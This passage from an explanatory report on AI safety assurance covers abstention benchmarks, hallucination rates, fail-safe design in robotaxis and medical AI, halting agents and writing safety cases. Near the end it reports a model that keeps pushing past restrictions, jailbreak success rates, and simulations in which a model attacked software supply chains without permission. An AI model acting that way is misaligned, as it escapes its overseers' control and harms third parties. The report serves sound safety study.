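*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of whether models abstain when they should. It tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions cover six situations: the answer is unknown, the question has a false premise, the model's information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear. One example gives a dog's prescription as 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight.

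For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or explained why the question had no answer. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

The main measure was how often models abstained when they should have. This ranged from nearly always on one set of unknowable questions to almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better. For example, Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) performed about the same as the one with 8 billion.

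Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that the extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented missing information. Some expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning problems but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction helped, although the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

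The models in this study, such as GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The hospital can still use the study as a source of test questions. Patients often leave out their weight, their other medicines or the strength of their tablets, and a test made only of answerable questions would not show whether the assistant asks for these details.

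### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently compares AI models. It covers a narrower ability than AbstentionBench because every question has a short, definite answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original design, with questions from business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. They instruct each model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are:

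*accuracy = correct ÷ all questions*

*hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)*

Accuracy measures a model's knowledge by the share of all questions it answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% that got 90 of 100 questions right would therefore have given about 6 wrong answers.

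In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. The current version has 3,000 questions, which each model attempts once without tools, according to the methodology page of Artificial Analysis. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for three other models. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, from which the other figures follow:

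| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct, per 100 questions | Incorrect, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 50% | About 65 | About 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58 | 4 to 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48 | About 2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most right answers of these three but also by far the most wrong ones. The best choice depends on how much harm an error does. On these figures, Gemini 4 Argon is a better choice than Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. A hospital would probably put the ratio much higher.

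Accuracy and hallucination rate can vary independently. In April, on the older version of the test, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists the small model LFM3-1.7B among the three with the lowest rates, at 8%. It also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high effort, so a buyer should check the rate for the setting they will use.

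The hospital can't use any of these rates directly in its calculation. The test asks models for isolated facts and gives them no reference to consult, while the hospital's assistant searches a reference and gives advice to patients. The hospital could use the figures to choose which models to try, then measure abstention on its own messages.

### The hospital's hand-over rule

In the invented example, the software generates ten drafts for each message and scores how much they disagree about medicines, doses and warnings. The hospital sets a threshold on this score so that the assistant hands over the least certain 20% of messages, or 40,000 a year, to a pharmacist, who answers them without seeing a draft. The hospital keeps the threshold fixed and lets the share vary, because a rule that always handed over exactly 20% would let more doubtful drafts through in a month with many strange messages.

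Suppose the rule removes at least 60% of the dangerous drafts. With the 95% bounds from the tests, the calculation becomes:

*200 dangerous drafts × 40% left × 20% missed by pharmacists × 10% that injure = 1.6 serious injuries a year*

Without the rule, the figure was 4 injuries. This result depends heavily on the rule removing 60% of the dangerous drafts, and that percentage needs its own evidence. Handing over 20% of messages at random would remove only 20% of the dangerous drafts, leaving 3.2 injuries. To reach 60%, the messages handed over must be six times as likely to produce a dangerous draft as those the assistant keeps.

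The hospital's earlier tests can't establish this. Graders found no dangerous drafts among the 3,750 they read, so there were none to test the rule on. The planted errors don't help either, since people wrote them and they can't be used to measure the assistant's uncertainty. The hospital needs dangerous drafts that the assistant wrote itself. If it collected 100 of them and the rule caught 70, it could claim with 95% confidence that the rule catches at least 60% of drafts like those. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, finding 100 in ordinary messages would mean grading about 100,000 drafts. The hospital would have to look among unusually difficult messages instead, and argue that the errors there resemble the ones in ordinary use.

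The rule's benefit also depends on which dangerous drafts it removes. Suppose, as before, that 40 of the 200 result from gaps in the patient's record, and that pharmacists miss 80% of those and 10% of the others. Ten drafts based on the same incomplete record will tend to agree with one another, so the rule may miss them. If all 120 drafts that the rule removes come from the other 160, it removes 60% of the dangerous drafts but reduces expected injuries by only 25%, from 4.8 to 3.6.

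With the stricter bounds needed for 95% confidence overall, the rule lowers the estimate from 5.4 to just over 2, still slightly above the limit. If the hospital also introduced the redesigned checking screen, the estimate would be about 0.9, though this treats the 60% as certain.

Pharmacists will make mistakes on the 40,000 messages they answer alone, and the resulting injuries count towards the hospital's tolerance too. At the old average of 3 injuries per 200,000 messages, they would cause 0.6 injuries a year, and probably more, because many of these messages are harder than average. Added to the 1.6, that gives 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2. Unless the hospital also improves its checking, it has to keep injuries from the handed-over messages to 0.4 a year, one-third below its pharmacists' old rate.

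## Making the system fail safely

The invented hospital's hand-over rule protects patients only if pharmacists have time to answer the messages they receive. A patient who waits three days for a reply won't receive a dangerous draft from the assistant, but may spend those days taking two drugs that are unsafe together. A safe failure leaves people and property at acceptable risk, so the hospital has to plan for both the assistant stopping and what happens afterwards.

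### Stopping, reduced function and backups

Engineers distinguish three responses to a failure:

- **Stopping safely:** the system ceases to act and stays in a harmless condition. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, for example, so a broken hose makes them clamp on.
- **Continuing with reduced function:** the system gives up part of its task and carries on with the rest, as when a car with a faulty sensor drives slowly to a garage.
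- **Continuing in full on a backup:** a second system takes over the whole task. Airliners carry several flight computers so that the crew can lose one and still fly normally.

A single system can combine these responses. Cruise (2024), at the time General Motors' robotaxi company, graded faults in its cars by how much driving ability they left:

| Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|
| Full, because the fault is minor | Drive on until the end of the shift |
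| Enough to finish the trip | Finish it, under stricter limits if needed, then return for repair |
| At risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| Main driving system partly lost | Slow to a stop on the secondary system, away from high-risk places such as intersections |
| Main driving system wholly lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

As a fault gets worse, the car has fewer good places to stop. A car that pulls over when the fault first appears may reach a parking bay, while one that drives on until its main system fails may have to stop in traffic. An operator who tolerates early faults to avoid interrupting trips therefore risks the car stopping somewhere worse.

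### Choosing a response

The choice depends on whether a safe state exists and how long the system needs to reach it. A response works only if

*time to detect the fault + time to switch + time to reach the safe state < time until the fault causes harm*

When a lift develops a fault, it can stop within a second or two and hold its passengers safely, so stopping is enough. A car on a motorway may be 30 seconds from the hard shoulder, so it still needs enough steering and braking to drive for that long. An airliner over an ocean may be three hours from a runway, so its crew need a backup that can fly it the whole way.

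A state that is safe at first may not stay safe. The hospital's assistant can stop writing drafts almost instantly, but patients then get no reply until a person takes over. The delay may be harmless for days if a patient has asked whether to keep tablets in the fridge, but it may be dangerous within an hour if a patient has taken a double dose of heart tablets. The hospital has to put a person in the assistant's place before the delay becomes dangerous.

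A backup model needs its own evidence that it is safe. If the hospital kept a second model from another supplier, it could not use the 3,750 drafts it has already graded as evidence for that model, and grading as many again would take another 250 hours. The two models might also fail on the same messages.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers often can't verify a complex controller, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. In run-time assurance, they pair it with a monitor and a much simpler controller that they can verify. The monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over now, and switches to it when waiting any longer would be unsafe. Lui Sha described an early version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

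Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line, at 5 metres per second squared, and needs half a second to take over. The distance it needs at speed *v* is

*stopping distance = 0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 5)*

At 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour, the stopping distance is 12.5 + 62.5 = 75 metres. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before a stationary obstacle is closer than that, whatever the neural network is doing. If the sensors can see reliably for only 90 metres, the monitor also has to keep the car below about 99 kilometres per hour, because the simple controller could not stop within 90 metres from a higher speed.

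The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller. A computer continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a map of the terrain. If recovery is about to become impossible, for example because the pilot has fainted, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. The designers made the computer wait until nearly the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

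Run-time assurance works best when engineers can define "safe" as a measurable quantity, such as a distance to an obstacle. Nobody can define good medical advice this way, but the hospital can still use run-time assurance to check doses. A short program could compare every dose in a draft with the maximum in the medicines reference and send the message to a pharmacist if any dose exceeds it. The program would catch a tenfold overdose, but not a missing warning or a dose that is wrong only for this patient.

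The method also relies on the monitor receiving accurate information and on the simple response being safe in the circumstances, and neither was true in Cruise's worst crash.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour, threw her into the next lane and fled. A Cruise car with nobody on board was travelling in that lane and hit her less than a second after she landed there. Cruise later published an investigation by a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent reconstructed what the car did next:

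| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again in order to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers an immediate stop |
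| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to make an emergency stop and stay there after a serious frontal impact, and to move to the outermost lane, out of active traffic, after a less severe one. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the software relied on detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg at the edge of the lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and chose the response for a less severe collision.

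The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still even though the software had misjudged the collision.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The manoeuvre worked as Cruise had designed it and would have reduced the risk after a scrape with another car. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

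Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the industry calls the condition the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, which doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

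Cruise and Koopman also disagree about the first impact. Cruise says the car "unavoidably struck her", and Exponent thinks the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman cites figures from Exponent's own report to argue that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. She was then 21.5 feet ahead and the car was doing 18.4 mph. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about half the acceleration of gravity if the brakes act at once, and about three-quarters if they act a quarter of a second later. A good car on a dry road can brake that hard in either case, but with little margin.

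The case for changing the pull-over response doesn't depend on that dispute, because the car had already stopped. Staying put for a few more seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit would have carried a small risk of another car running into it, while moving with a person underneath carried a very large risk to that person. A safer rule would keep the car still after any contact with a person or unidentified object until someone had checked around and under the car.

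The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise updated the software and filed a recall in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The Waymo stops of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

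Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. When city officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

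Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, and Waymo says the practice had worked during smaller outages. In a larger outage, it can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. Suppose 50 remote staff each settle a request in 30 seconds, so together they clear 100 a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long, but at 120 the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a car that joins then will wait six minutes. Each stationary car also blocks others, which may then ask for help too.

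In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that day show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that staff may have to clear such a jam by freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats every car as independent. He also considers explanations that Waymo's account doesn't mention, such as lost wireless connections or cars that rejected the advice they received.

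Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the definition of a minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, a Level 4 system must reach this condition without human help, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in active traffic, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That reduces the number of requests to staff during a power cut, but doesn't ensure that staff could cope with another event that affects the whole fleet. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

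Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

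In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of what it called an imminent hazard. Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order reduces the whole fleet's function by removing freeways from its operational design domain while leaving other roads.

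All of this is consistent with Waymo's low rate of injury crashes, because a stationary car rarely injures anyone. Crash statistics can look excellent even when stopped cars delay an ambulance. Robotaxi companies need a separate measure of that harm, such as how many minutes their cars block a lane or an emergency vehicle.

### An eye-screening system that could decline to answer

IDx-DR, which was tested in a 2018 medical trial, is an early example of a product designed to fail safely. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It was the first system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

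*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. Before the trial, Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and his colleagues set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the system detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it whom the system clears). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

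The sensitivity result would not have met the stricter standard the hospital has adopted. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been below the threshold. The interval for specificity lay entirely above its threshold.

IDx-DR could also report that an image was too poor to use. The clinic's staff would then take new photographs, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary, and refer the patient to an eye specialist if the images were still too poor. Of 852 patients with a reliable diagnosis to compare against, 33 (about 4%) ended without a result. At that rate, a clinic that screens 1,000 patients a year would need about 40 specialist appointments for such cases.

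This is a good example of safe failure because the system detects a specific problem, the clinic's staff know what to do next, and a patient can usually wait a few weeks for a specialist. But it protects only against poor photographs. The system also missed about one in eight patients who had the disease, and their images had passed the quality check.

The company later renamed the product LumineticsCore, and US regulators have authorised rival systems. In a later trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to AI screening at their clinic or to an ordinary referral for an eye examination. Everyone offered AI screening completed it, while 22% of those given a referral completed an examination. But only 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result went on to see an eye specialist. Clinics that refer patients to a specialist therefore have to check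 that they attend.

### Stopping language models and agents

For a chatbot, the simplest safe failure is to refuse. Refusing avoids misleading the user, but a person who asks about an overdose still needs help, so the refusal should say how to get it. Agents are harder to stop safely because they may be halfway through a task. An agent that stops after deleting a patient's old medicines list, but before saving the new one, leaves the record worse than if it had never started. Database engineers avoid this by grouping steps into a transaction, so that either all the changes are saved or none are.

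Developers can prepare for failures by agents in several ways:

- **Limited permissions** cap the harm before anything goes wrong. An agent with read-only access to patient records can't corrupt them, however badly it fails.
- **Asking first** suits actions that nobody can reverse, such as paying an invoice or submitting a tip to the police. If the agent asks before all 300 of its daily actions, its user will soon approve them without reading.
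- **Undoing** makes fewer questions necessary. A system can keep deleted files for 30 days, or hold each email for ten minutes before sending it.
- **Halting** stops the agent from outside when the other measures have failed.

OpenAI combines several of these. In principle, employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must run a program that checks potentially risky operations and sends them back to the user, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

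A model's own tendency to stop is less dependable. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying. The earlier models failed safely without anyone having to design for it, and the persistence that makes the new model useful removed that protection. Developers therefore need a way to halt an agent without its cooperation.

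In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company contains models during research and protects against harm after release. For research, the company has built a central system for tracking and stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay comes from stored copies of permission checks and that OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. The stop acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

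The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to stop the model, so they don't include the time taken to notice the problem and make that decision. An agent that takes two actions a second could take another 70 before the halt. Halting its output doesn't recall messages it has already sent, and programs it has started may keep running. The figure covers OpenAI's research systems, so it doesn't show how quickly a customer could stop an agent in a business.

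OpenAI also designed Control Room so that models stop producing output if Control Room goes down. The train's air brakes work on the same principle. This design suits research, where a pause mainly wastes time and money. If the hospital adopted it, every fault in the stopping system would interrupt replies to patients, so the hospital would need pharmacists ready to take over.

Restarting a system needs as much care as stopping it. When OpenAI tightened its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, it first restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

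### What Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it, as appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power would not satisfy this requirement if losing power were dangerous.

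Article 15(4) applies whether or not a person intervenes when a system fails. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from their interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

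Neither article sets a time limit, so a provider could satisfy the wording on stop buttons with a button that works too late. The Cruise car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, sooner than any person could have pressed a button. In such cases the automatic response has to provide the protection, and Article 15 covers that response. The two articles start to apply at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules. They would not apply directly to a robotaxi, because cars come under separate EU vehicle laws.

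### Testing the failure behaviour

Most failure responses seldom run in ordinary use, so their defects can go unnoticed for years. Engineers test them by fault injection, which means causing a fault deliberately and watching what happens. They can cut a connection, delay an answer, feed in a wrong record or switch off the monitor. The HAZOP table from the description stage already lists faults to try.

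For each fault, the engineers measure how long the system takes to detect it, how long it then takes to reach a safe state, and what harm could occur in the meantime. NIST likewise recommends collecting figures on time to response and time to repair. The hospital runs its tests on a copy of the system with old messages, so no patient is at risk. The invented results might be:

| Injected fault | Time to detect | Further time to a safe state | Effect in the meantime |
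|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops answering | 30 seconds | 1 minute | Messages wait slightly longer |
| One request in four fails | 40 minutes | 1 minute | About 4 messages go missing until staff recover them |
| The medicines reference reverts to last year's edition | 24 hours | 10 minutes | The assistant writes about 440 drafts from old information |

The complete failure is the easiest to handle because everyone notices it. The outdated reference is the most dangerous because the drafts look normal and the assistant expresses no doubt. If the software checked the edition date every hour, the number of affected drafts would fall from 440 to fewer than 20.

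Injecting one fault at a time can miss the worst cases. In the Cruise crash, the car would probably have stayed still if it had only misjudged the collision, and it would have made an emergency stop if only its map had been faulty. It moved because both errors occurred together. But 40 possible faults make 780 pairs, so engineers usually have to test only the pairs that could defeat the same safeguard.

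The scale of a test also matters. Waymo's confirmation requests worked in small outages, and a test with ten cars would not have revealed the queue. A fleet operator can simulate a fault in every car at once and find the point at which requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

The rule of three applies here as well. If a system handles 300 independently chosen faults without an unsafe result, its engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 faults of that kind. They can't extend the claim to faults that nobody thought of.

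### Staffing the hospital's fallback

The hospital's fallback is its pharmacists, so it has to work out whether it has enough of them. It receives 200,000 messages a year, or about 550 a day (all the figures for the hospital are invented). If the assistant hands over 20% of them, pharmacists have to answer about 110 a day. At 5 minutes each, that is about 9 hours of work a day. If the assistant fails completely, they have to answer all 550, which takes about 46 hours.

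If checking each of the other 440 drafts takes 2 minutes, the pharmacists have about 24 hours of work on a normal day, and four of them working 7 hours each can do 28. During an outage, they can write only 336 replies in those 28 hours, so 214 patients get no answer that day. Once the assistant is working again, the pharmacists have about 4 spare hours a day, so they need more than two days to clear the backlog.

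Published records give some idea of how much downtime to expect. In late November 2026, OpenAI's status page showed 99.97% uptime for its programming interfaces and 99.26% for ChatGPT. Over a year, those rates would mean under 3 hours of downtime for the programming interfaces and about 65 hours for ChatGPT, though OpenAI warns that individual customers' experience may differ.

An average also hides long interruptions. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an incident of about three and a half hours in which up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. Maintenance had caused both copies of a database to fail at the same time, so the second copy did not help. Other faults are partial. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty code change that made one model less reliable for about 20 minutes in July 2025. The hospital's software should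 therefore raise an alarm when the share of failed requests rises, even if some requests still succeed.

If messages arrived evenly through the day, an outage of three and a half hours would add about 80 to the pharmacists' queue, which they could absorb with some overtime. For longer outages, the hospital arranges to have three more pharmacists on call, bringing the total to 49 pharmacist-hours a day. It also prepares a reduced service, in which a simple program moves messages about double doses, new symptoms and a short list of high-risk medicines to the front of the queue. Every patient receives an automatic notice of the delay, with a number to call for urgent problems. Because the program will miss emergencies described in ordinary words, a pharmacist skims all new messages once an hour.

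The hospital has to count any injuries during outages towards its tolerance. At the pharmacists' old rate of 3 injuries per 200,000 messages, a day without the assistant would add about 0.008 expected injuries, and ten such days a year would add about 0.08. These figures assume patients get answers as quickly as they used to. If the queue grows, the delay could easily become the larger danger, so the hospital sets a one-hour limit for messages at the front of the queue.

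Twice a year, the pharmacists work for a morning without the assistant while the hospital times them. Answering some messages unaided every day helps keep them in practice, but the 5 minutes is only an estimate. If a drill shows they need 7 minutes, covering a full day's outage would take 64 hours of work, and three extra pharmacists would not be enough.

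## Writing the safety argument

The invented hospital now has a folder of results: graded drafts, a test with planted errors, a hand-over rule, fault-injection tests and staffing calculations. A reader can't tell from the folder whether the service meets its limit on injuries, because nobody has written down how the results fit together or what they leave out. Engineers write this down in a safety case.

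In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe four components of a safety case: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system has to meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. They distinguish a safety case from a collection of relevant information and from a checklist of good practices. The writer has to explain why the information is enough, and the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

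When the hospital tries to write the argument, it finds a gap. With the hand-over rule and the redesigned checking screen, its estimates for all routes to injury add up to about 1.9 injuries a year, just under the limit of 2. But only the estimate for dangerous drafts is a cautious upper bound. The estimate for messages that pharmacists answer alone relies on the old service's average of 3 injuries a year, and the true average could be as high as 4.9. In that case the total would be over 2.2, so the hospital's results, though each is accurate, don't show that injuries will stay within the limit.

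### Building the hospital's case

Many writers of safety cases use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a fact that readers can check, and an argument explains why the evidence or a set of smaller claims supports a larger claim. The main alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has boxes for goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Which notation a writer uses matters less than whether a reader can follow each line from the top of the diagram to a piece of evidence.

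The hospital starts with its top claim, which includes the conditions of use:

*During its first year, the service will cause no more than 1 expected serious injury per 100,000 messages, among all patients who write to it, provided that the hospital uses the tested version of the assistant, keeps the hand-over rule on and has a pharmacist check every draft.*

The developer divides the top claim, that the system is safe enough to deploy, into smaller claims that it can support. For each smaller claim, the developer writes down a doubt that would defeat the claim if correct, which safety engineers call a defeater.

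| Sub-claim | Evidence (invented) | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous | Graders found no dangerous draft among 3,750 | The test ran in summer, and winter questions are riskier |
| The hand-over rule removes at least 60% of dangerous drafts | It caught 70 out of 100 | Those 100 came from unusually hard messages |
| Pharmacists catch nearly all the rest | They caught 190 of 200 planted errors | Real errors are harder to see |
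| At most 1 missed draft in 10 causes serious injury | Five doctors and pharmacists gave estimates | They share a mistaken belief about a medicine |
| Pharmacists' own replies and edits cause no more than 0.9 injuries a year | The old service's injury record | The old record is incomplete, or the handed-over messages are harder |
| Outages add fewer than 0.1 injuries a year | Fault-injection tests and timed drills | A long outage coincides with staff illness |
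| No other route to injury matters | HAZOP and STPA studies | Relatives act on replies that patients forward |

This kind of argument is called decomposition, and it works only if the parts cover the whole. The last row lists that assumption as a separate claim, so a reviewer can challenge it.

The claim about pharmacists needs another kind of argument, called substitution. The hospital wants to know how many real errors pharmacists catch, but it has tested them on planted errors. To apply the test results to real errors, it has to claim that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A reviewer could object that errors caused by gaps in the patient's record are harder to spot than planted ones.

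The hospital can repeat the test with record gaps among the planted errors, have the assistant ask patients what else they take, or make a separate claim about record gaps and support it with its own evidence. It needs to answer the objection, not just list it, because the top claim may be false if the objection is correct.

### Judging confidence in the top claim

The top claim states a level of risk, but readers also need to know how likely that claim is to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this distinction to weather forecasting. A forecaster may predict sunshine all day, and past records may show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. That 95% reliability is separate from what the forecast predicts.

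Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence for a small part of a cybersecurity safety case, with seven components that all had to be true. They used two methods:

*product method: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇*

*sum of doubts: confidence = 1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − c₇)]*

Each *c* is the probability that one component is true. The product is correct if the components are independent, while the sum of doubts gives a lower limit on confidence in the whole even if they are not. By either method, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component.

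The hospital's case also has seven sub-claims. If its staff are 95% sure of each, they can be only 70% sure of the top claim by the product method and 65% by the sum of doubts. To be 95% sure of the top claim, they would need to be about 99.3% sure of each sub-claim. They could hardly be that sure that 1 missed draft in 10 causes injury, since the experts' best guesses varied so widely. The problem is worse in longer arguments. With 40 components, each 99% certain, the product method gives only 67%.

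A writer can raise confidence by making a weaker claim, such as a higher limit on injuries, or by supporting the same claim with more than one kind of evidence. For example, the hospital could also grade a sample of replies that pharmacists have already approved. As with safeguards, the gain depends on how independent the two sources of evidence are. The same graders would probably read both samples, which would make them less independent.

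Doubt about the argument matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose a developer argues that its model meets this limit, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

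The probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts, which lets other people repeat the process. But the models could make the same mistake each time, so repeating it would not show that the answers are right. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence, but say that trying to do so can improve the safety case. The estimates are more useful for finding the weakest sub-claim than for certifying the top-level claim.

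### Three arguments about highly capable models

Developers of the most capable models can argue that a model is unable to cause a particular harm, that safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that it would not do so even if it could.

An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety argument. If a model can't help with a cyberattack, its developer doesn't have to show that every safeguard works or predict how the model will behave. Developers of weaker models have relied on this argument for years, often without writing it down.

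A safeguards argument needs evidence of how often people get past the protections. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, according to OpenAI. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers high-risk, so its safety case would need attackers' success rate against all these protections together.

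A propensity argument is about what the model tends to do when it has a choice. It covers harm that starts with the model itself, which refusing users' requests does little to prevent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.

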